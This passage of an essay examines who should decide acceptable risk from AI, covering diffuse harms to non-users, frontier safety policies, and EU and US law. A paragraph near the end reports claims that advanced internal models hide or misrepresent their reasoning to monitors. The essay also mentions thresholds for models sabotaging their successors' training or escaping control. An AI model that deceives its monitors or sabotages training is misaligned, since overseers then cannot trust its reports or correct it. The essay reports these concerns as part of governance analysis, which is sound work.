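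Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with the same data and could not reproduce such neat results. Starr had drawn the involuntary curve through only four points, for cars, airliners, electric power and natural hazards. He had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without that point, the acceptable risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit on the involuntary curve, and with the power 1.8 on the voluntary curve. The two new curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them.

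The data were also unreliable. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much of the economy depended on it. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the sixth power of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a million.

Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and control are important to whether people accept a risk. They acknowledged that Starr had included proper caveats that others ignored. A more basic problem is that accident records show what people put up with, which may be more risk than they would have agreed to. A family living beside a chemical plant may have had no say when it opened and no money to move.

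Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, argues that societal risks raise more ethical controversy than individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, because people have less choice about societal risks. That supports a stricter limit for non-users than for users, but not any particular ratio between the two. British nuclear regulators set a tenfold difference between workers and the public, which is much smaller than Starr's factor of 1,000.

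### Harm too thin to detect

Deaths from the same cause are just as final when the victims live on different continents, but they are much harder to connect with that cause. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why with three imaginary chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it.

| Chemical and disease | Usual cases per 1,000 | Cases with exposure | What investigators can find |
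|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rare liver cancer | Almost none | 5 | The individual victims |
| B: leukaemia | 10 | 15 | A rise in cases, but not whom the chemical harmed |
| C: lung cancer | 100 | 105 | Nothing |

The three chemicals do equal harm, but only A's victims can prove it. Hansson is slightly too optimistic about detecting the harm from B, because in a group of 1,000, chance alone would produce 15 or more cases of leukaemia about one time in 12. A careful investigator would want a larger group. Among 5,000 people, the rise in leukaemia from 50 cases to 75 would be clear, but the rise in lung cancer from 500 to 525 would still look like chance.

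Hansson says that, as a rule of thumb, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about 10% of the usual rate. About one person in ten dies of the most common fatal diseases, such as coronary disease, so a pollutant could kill one person in 100 without anyone detecting it. Most proposals for a risk too small to worry about are between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Hansson calls the difference between the risks science can detect and the risks people find acceptable an "ethical gap".

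Over a 70-year life, the AI system's risk to each non-user adds up to about seven in a million. That is within the range of those proposals, and more than 1,000 times too small to detect. An extra 700 deaths a year would not stand out in the world's death statistics either, so a regulator could never use those statistics to prove that the system was harmful. About 60 million people die each year, of whom more than 50 million would be non-users. Even if that number varied only by chance, it would typically change by about 7,000 from one year to the next, ten times the system's effect. Epidemics and heatwaves change it far more.

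Demanding proof of harm thus favours the activity, especially when its harms are spread thinly. Scientists rightly require proof of a claimed effect, because this keeps false claims out of the textbooks. But Hansson argues that it would be irrational and morally indefensible for an official to ignore every warning that falls short of scientific proof. He wants officials to be able to act directly on suggestive data, and scientists to judge the quality of that data by a standard of proof that suits the decision.

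A lower standard of proof would also block more harmless products. Hansson himself points out that nobody could consistently revise the standard for all the basic science a toxicologist relies on.

Indirect evidence can fill part of the gap. Hansson gives the example of pouring a little hot water into a lake. No thermometer would register the change, but we know from physics that the lake is warmer. Similarly, if investigators showed that a model writes convincing scams, that criminals use it and that some recipients pay, they could be confident that the model increases fraud, even if the national total did not visibly change.

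Compensating victims becomes harder as the evidence of who was harmed gets weaker. If full compensation is $500,000, a court can pay that to each of chemical A's five victims, for a total of $2.5 million. Chemical B also harmed five people, but the court cannot tell which five of the 15 patients they are, so it might pay each patient a third of the full amount. For chemical C, splitting $2.5 million among 105 patients would give each about $23,800, so the five it harmed would get less than a twentieth of what they had lost.

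### Fraud, hacking and lost jobs

AI fraud is like lung cancer in Hansson's example because fraud was already common before AI. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose 33%, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. If a single model had added 1% to the 2024 figure, it would have cost victims about $160 million, and the increase would have been invisible within the overall rise. Many of those victims would have been people who do not benefit from the model, such as a pensioner who has never used a chatbot and cannot tell that one wrote the scam email.

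A cyberattack leaves clearer traces, but victims may still be unable to find out whether AI played a part. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, and stole data on about 190 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company. If criminals used an AI model in such an attack today, the victims would know what they had lost but probably not which model was used. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI laboratories' secrecy about their tests and safety measures makes it hard to establish who is liable for a harm. It proposes fuller safety documentation, drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and healthcare.

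Job losses that are obvious in one occupation may not be visible in the economy as a whole. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or about 20 million a year. If AI cost 200,000 people their jobs in a year, it would raise the yearly total by 1%, well below Hansson's 10%. If half of those people were translators or junior programmers, the effect on these occupations would be obvious. An investigator's findings therefore depend partly on which groups the investigator thinks to examine.

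The people who lose their jobs may also use AI, and they benefit as customers if it makes goods cheaper. But spreading a gain or a loss across many people can change how much it matters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes a scale of Starr's on which one person's disability for a year is worse than 365 people's disability for a day each. By the same reasoning, one worker's loss of a $50,000 salary is worse than the loss of a dollar by each of 50,000 customers, and a fraud that takes a dollar from each of a million people does less harm than one that ruins 20. This reasoning does not make the 700 deaths matter less, because the system spreads only the risk across many people, and each person who dies bears the full loss.

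Companies' safety frameworks tend to leave out harms of this kind. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, calls them "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023 and identified four filters that a risk usually has to pass before a company includes it in its framework. The filters are whether the company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit the company's response, and how much addressing it would put the company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

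Maynard's main example is persuasion, the use of a model to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it as one of four main risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, but Maynard notes that it had published no thresholds for these. In May 2026 a similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in the governance framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but regulators had begun to influence the list.

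A high severity floor almost always excludes diffuse harm. A model that doubled all the internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 would have caused $16.6 billion of damage, well short of OpenAI's floor of hundreds of billions. The system in the eight-billion example might also fall below the floor, because it causes 800 deaths a year rather than thousands. Over three years it would cause 2,400, so whether it reaches the floor could depend on the period the company chose. OpenAI has a sensible reason for a floor, since a framework for preventing catastrophes would lose focus if it covered every scam, but someone else then has to keep track of the scams.

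### Benefits that reach non-users

Patra and Upreti write in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance* that "the risk and impact is borne by the public at large", while the expertise stays in private firms. An obvious reply is that the public also gets many of the benefits. A patient may recover because her doctor used AI, even if she has never used it herself. When a programmer uses a model to fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone whose data passes through that software is safer. Altman's case for wide access is stronger if he can count these people among those who benefit.

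If the reply is true, many non-users may also benefit, which would make most of the theories easier to satisfy. A non-user who gains more than she risks has little to complain about beforehand, and she receives something in return for the risk, as Hansson's exchange requires. In the eight-billion example, the system would have to save more than 700 non-users a year for the average non-user to gain more than she risks.

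To test the reply, researchers would have to measure the effects on non-users separately. A company could release a model in some regions several months before others, and researchers could compare fraud, illness and employment among non-users in the early and late regions. Releasing the model worldwide on a single day makes this comparison impossible because it leaves no one unexposed.

Such a study might have to be very large. Suppose 5% of non-users normally lose money to fraud each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group of regions. To detect a rise to 5.1%, they would need about 750,000. They could survey 8,000 people per group, but for 750,000 they would probably need bank records.

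Benefits can be as hard to detect as harms. If the system prevented 1,000 deaths among the 7 billion non-users by slightly improving hospitals everywhere, no death statistics would show it. A company that dismisses diffuse harms as unproven should not rely on unproven diffuse benefits. The benefits of a new drug are easier to measure, because a trial can show how many deaths it prevents per thousand patients, and hospitals can count the patients. Comparing only what people can count would therefore favour a system that produces cures and small increases in fraud over one that mainly prevents cyberattacks, since attacks that never happened are hard to count.

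Researchers would also have to subtract the benefits that existing models would have given non-users anyway, and find out which non-users gain. A drug that saved 1,000 non-users a year would more than offset the 700 deaths on average. But if all 1,000 lived in countries that could afford the drug, the 2 billion people in the poorest countries would still suffer about 200 deaths a year without benefiting from it.

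## Who sets the limits for AI now?

Non-users get no vote on whether a company releases a system like the one in the eight-billion example. The companies that build the most capable models decide how much risk is acceptable, under policies that they write and can change. Laws in the European Union and California now require companies to put such policies in writing, and a New York law will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on the risk a general-purpose model may pose.

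### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had followed, according to GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, names four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. The fourth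 covers systems that automate research, especially AI research.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the first threshold, Anthropic thinks developers should make a "strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

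Both phrases contain value judgements. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 and a model raises it to 1.5 in 1,000. The attack becomes 50% more likely, but the added chance is only 1 in 2,000. Whether that is a significant increase depends on how many people the attack would kill and how much the public benefits from the model. How strong an argument has to be depends on how much harm would follow if it were wrong, which philosophers call inductive risk. The argument should therefore be stronger for a model that could help someone start an epidemic than for one that could help a swindler.

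The fourth threshold shows how much can depend on a definition. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if better methods and more computation had together been giving a ninefold gain each year, the yearly gain would have to reach 81-fold.

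In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress held steady, even if that progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend does not point to runaway acceleration. But if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would still not be crossed, even though AI was doing a large part of the work. This matters because Anthropic's firmest promises about outside review and delaying a model apply only above this threshold.

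Crossing a threshold does not by itself settle whether Anthropic goes ahead. In regular Risk Reports, the company explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report.

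This comes close to the expected value rule, but it doesn't require Anthropic to calculate anything. The policy doesn't specify how to weigh lives saved against lives endangered. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it may also count its ability to do safety research and influence policy as a benefit of continuing. That may well be good for the public, but a company that counts its place at the frontier as a benefit to safety will find it easier to justify almost any release that keeps it there.

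### The end of the promise to pause

The previous policy was stricter in its wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks that low. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

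One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

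Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one.

Another reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

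Its main argument, though, is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The table illustrates this with two companies that can each continue or wait for better safeguards. The figures, which are invented, give the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

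| | Company B waits | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | 1% | 4% |
| Company A continues | 4% | 3% |

If B continues, A reduces the risk from 4% to 3% by continuing too. If B waits, A reduces it from 4% to 1% by waiting too. Two companies that cared only about the total risk would therefore both wait once each could see the other waiting. But a company that thinks having the market to itself is worth more than three extra percentage points of risk will continue whatever its rival does, and only an outside rule will stop it.

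The argument also depends on the claim that a lone pause makes things worse. If waiting alone brought the risk down to 2%, A should wait whatever B does. Whether a lone pause would make things better or worse is a question of fact, but it is very hard to answer unless somebody tries one. Even if Anthropic is right, it is a value judgement whether a company may expose people to a risk because someone else would otherwise expose them to a greater one.

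Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case people worry about most, in which a less careful rival is close behind. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

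GovAI's assessment was rather negative at first and became more positive on closer reading. It agrees that the collective action problem is real. It points out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI prefers an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep, and it welcomes the Risk Reports, which cover models in internal use as well as public ones.

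GovAI worries most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and admitting to high risk in a report that justifies release will not have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that by its own logic, the company should press harder for regulation.

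GovAI complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In late April the company partly addressed this objection by giving the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it took a small step back. It had shared completely unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it guarantees them only to a group of at least 200.

The case for honesty is persuasive but incomplete. The old policy never put a number on its "acceptable levels", so it did little to fix a limit in advance, and the new policy does not try to.

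### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of model capability. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the lower level, "High", until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the upper level, "Critical", the company must also minimize the risks sufficiently during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the directions for preventing misuse sensible but says it is very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice".

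Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe enough, before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes these reviews as showing how the company has reduced risks to "manageable levels". As part of this process, Google's own governance bodies explicitly decide whether a risk is acceptable. An update in April 2026 added a lower set of capability levels so that the company could notice less extreme risks sooner.

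| Company | Who makes the final decision | Stated standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined by the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks |
| Google DeepMind | Google's internal governance bodies | Risks are at "manageable levels" |

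Anthropic's standard allows a large risk if the benefits are large enough. The other two standards do not mention benefits, but somebody still has to decide how small a risk must be to be acceptable, and the value of the product probably affects that decision at least sometimes.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how such a standard works in practice. On 7 August 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, the company determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model at the Critical level and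 said that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections.

The release came 27 days after the first finding. That may have been long enough, since the company had put a great deal of work into safeguards and accepted real delays, but an outsider cannot use the word "sufficiently" to check. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and promised to revise it. It is also hard for outsiders to see how OpenAI organizes the work of applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

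### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. Its 65 criteria, drawn from the way other dangerous industries manage risk, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. Assessors gave each framework a percentage on each criterion, and the overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

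Every company SaferAI graded on risk tolerance scored less than 25%. To score well, a company has to state an acceptable level for each risk it covers, ideally as a numerical likelihood and severity. Part of the grade depends on how the company chose that level, including whether it consulted the public or asked a regulator for guidance. SaferAI found almost no evidence of either.

These grades are for documents, so a company with good habits and a vague policy will do badly. SaferAI also develops methods for expressing AI risk in numbers, and its criteria reward companies that use them. Someone who thinks numerical estimates are still too unreliable to use would give the frameworks better marks. That objection does not apply to consultation, because companies could ask people how much risk they would accept even if the risk cannot be measured precisely. The grades came out before Anthropic's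 February rewrite, which made its judgement about benefits more explicit but still set no level of acceptable risk.

### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not cover general-purpose models, and it does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice it will usually be the provider, because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

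The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards institutes, to write detailed technical standards for the EU's AI Act. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If such a standard specified an acceptable failure rate for recruitment software, a committee of mostly engineers and industry representatives would in effect have set the limit for Europe. If it specified only a procedure, each provider would set its own limit. The international standard for medical devices works this way, requiring manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

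Standards bodies could handle hard moral questions, such as how fair a system has to be, in two ways, and Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise both in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*. They could answer the questions themselves, but they lack democratic legitimacy, and their technical discussions tend to exclude the public. Or they could write down whatever consensus already exists, which the history of one large standards body suggests they usually do. Where there is no consensus, AI developers and users have to decide for themselves, and the standard gives people a false sense of safety.

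They would prefer standards that set minimum requirements for testing and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide also have the information they need. A hospital could then see how often a diagnostic system fails for different groups of patients and decide for itself whether that is good enough. This suits systems with an identifiable buyer who answers to the people affected. It does less when harm is spread across many people who have no body like a hospital board to decide on their behalf.

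In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, also from 2024, the same three scholars argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act, a system is supposed to be trustworthy if experts accept its risks. But people may reasonably distrust a system if they had no part in deciding which risks were acceptable, even when the experts did their work well.

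Article 9 was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, largely because the standards were not ready. For uses such as recruitment, the delay could last until December 2027. The European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay in spring 2026.

General-purpose models with systemic risk come under a different part of the Act, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how their providers can comply. A company that signs the code must define its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These are usually tiers of ability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The company must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still meet their duties under the Act.

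The Commission can fine a provider of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It has had these powers since August 2026. In Europe, a company therefore makes the first judgement about acceptable risk, but a public authority can reject it. That goes further than either of the American state laws.

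### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must happen in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

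Companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets each company choose its capability thresholds, its safeguards and the level of risk it will accept. A company's framework could openly accept a one in ten chance of a catastrophe without violating SB 53. The law's definition of "catastrophic" also does not control how companies use the word elsewhere. Anthropic's policy reserves it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and the company addresses California's lower bar in a separate document.

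The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Like "acceptable", "unreasonable" expresses a value judgement, but a court would have had the final say on what it meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

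The federal government wants fewer state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order as protecting AI innovation from the cost of varying state rules. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. California has continued to regulate AI, and in September 2026 it became the first state to adopt rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*.

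### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. It will also bring in an independent outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee this work. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the agreement says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

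Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Congress has not made any of it law. The Standard points out that the agreement states no penalty for breaking it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*, each company may choose its own evaluator and decide whether to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method.

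Under this agreement, even an honest outside auditor with full access would only check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its filter to stop 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, the auditor can test whether it does. Whether 95% is enough is a value judgement, which the agreement leaves to the company.

The same administration has shown that it can overrule a company. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most advanced models but declined to publish it. Officials who can force a company to withdraw a model without stating a limit have as much discretion as a company does, and developers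 can't know in advance what would satisfy the government.

### For and against company discretion

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they know the most about their models. A developer knows what went into training, can test a model without its safeguards, and sees how millions of people use it. Outside evaluators often have a few weeks and limited access. A regulator that set a numerical limit today would have to rely heavily on the companies' own estimates.

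Companies can also act quickly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. No public body could have written a rule in that time. The EPA, for example, still has not designated the areas that fail a soot limit it set in 2024. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, AI models mostly answered questions in a chat window. A law tailored to those models would have missed the agents that now browse the web and write software. Anthropic has since issued eight more versions of its policy.

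Neither argument proves as much as its supporters need it to. Knowing a model well helps someone estimate the chance of a disaster, but it does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. And a company that can change its policy in a week can loosen it as well as tighten it.

The strongest reason against letting companies decide is their conflict of interest. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn, The Standard reported that the sale could value it at $2 trillion. If delaying a model reduced that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion, 20,000 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. Companies have other reasons to be careful, since a disaster would drive away customers and bring lawsuits. These reasons are weakest for diffuse harm, because hardly anyone can trace it to the company responsible.

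Some of the people who build the models share the concern. Mills based the November report for Axios on more than two dozen sources. Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the models told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous and may not represent the thousands who work at the two companies. But their doubts weaken the argument from knowledge, which assumes that the people who know most about a model make the decisions. At both companies, executives make them with advice from the researchers who test the models.

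The companies can fairly point to OpenAI's pause in August and other evidence that they don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security and might hold back again "even when it costs us". These examples don't show how often companies do give in, because outsiders rarely hear about the delays that a company considered and rejected.

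The companies' knowledge advantage may also be shrinking. According to Axios's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. If so, developers learn less from testing their newest models than they did from testing earlier ones, and executives have weaker evidence for deciding whether to accept a risk.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good safety argument. It concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which arguments are adequate, under national regulation that different countries try to harmonise. A regulator would still need to know how much risk the public is willing to accept.

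## How could the public make the value choices?

A regulator could use the laws that representatives pass, comments on a draft rule, a panel, a citizens' assembly or a survey to learn how much risk people will accept. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union announced at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would define thresholds for intolerable risk themselves, and stressed the need for input from a range of trusted actors, which could mean a small group of professors or the whole electorate.

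| Route | What it would decide | How the answer becomes a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A number, or a principle for others to apply | It passes a law |
| Agency with public comment | A number for each kind of harm | It issues a rule, which courts can review |
| Expert and stakeholder panel | Draft thresholds and ways to test for them | A company or agency adopts them |
| Citizens' assembly | Which harms matter most and how much risk is tolerable | A legislature or agency adopts the answer |
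| Survey | Nothing by itself | Officials use the results as evidence |

### Legislatures and agencies

A legislature has the strongest claim to set a limit because voters can remove members who set a bad one. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make the EPA look again at any industry whose toxic emissions, even after the required controls, left the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. After such a review, the EPA still generally accepts risks of up to about one in 10,000. The one-in-a-million threshold therefore affects which industries the agency reviews more than how much they may emit.

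Majorities can use a legislature to impose risks on minorities. If 60% of a country's voters use an AI system and gain from it, they can outvote the 40% who only bear its risks. A limit on the risk to the most exposed person, like the one in the 1990 law, gives minorities some protection because it applies no matter how few people face that risk. It helps less when harm is diffuse and nobody is much more exposed than anyone else. In that case, a legislature could set a stricter limit for non-users than for users.

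Passing such a law in the United States would be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that after November's elections Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. An AI bill would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, including at least four Republicans, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. Overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects that to be hard without weakening the bill.

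A legislature can give an agency the power to act without a new vote each time. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly set such thresholds for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. The agency publishes a draft limit, invites comments and answers them.

Anyone may comment on a proposal, but most people with a one in 10 million chance of harm have little reason to read a long one, while a company with billions at stake can pay lawyers to do so. Who replies can change the result. Before a United Nations meeting on AI governance this summer, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop their own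 skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first.

Many Americans also distrust the officials who would write the rule. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry.

### Panels of experts and stakeholders

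In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists how far they agreed with 98 statements, and also ran a public consultation. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together, and that neither companies nor governments should do it alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them.

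The survey's respondents did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. The possible grounds it offered were people's preferences, expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and the limits in other industries. Most of the invitations went to a network of experts who advise the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so people who might sit on such panels were judging whether panels are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

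Choi and Rogers, in *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, describe a discussion between AI companies, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants accepted that thresholds are "laden with value judgements" and that expressing a risk in numbers can hide those judgements. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to stay involved in setting thresholds. The proposal is sensible but leaves open whose view prevails when these groups disagree.

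Third parties may gain acceptance more easily as inspectors than as judges of acceptable risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including limits on intolerable risk set by a third party. The experts most strongly supported incident reports, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release. All three produce information about a risk without determining how much of it people should accept.

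A panel also needs protection from the company it oversees. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content on its platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that an overseer must be able to make decisions that bind the company, choose its own members and rely on money the company cannot take back. They also want members from many regions. They are partly recommending their own institution, but Ziosi and colleagues give reasons to take the advice. In many supposedly external assessments of AI, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and defined its scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. One proposed remedy is for a regulator to keep a list of assessors and rotate them, with the work paid for from a common fund.

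An independent panel is not necessarily representative of the public. Someone decides how to divide its seats between industry and consumer groups, and people who have never used a chatbot rarely have an organisation to represent them.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by inviting individuals, usually chosen by lot so that they resemble the population. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society is willing to accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident.

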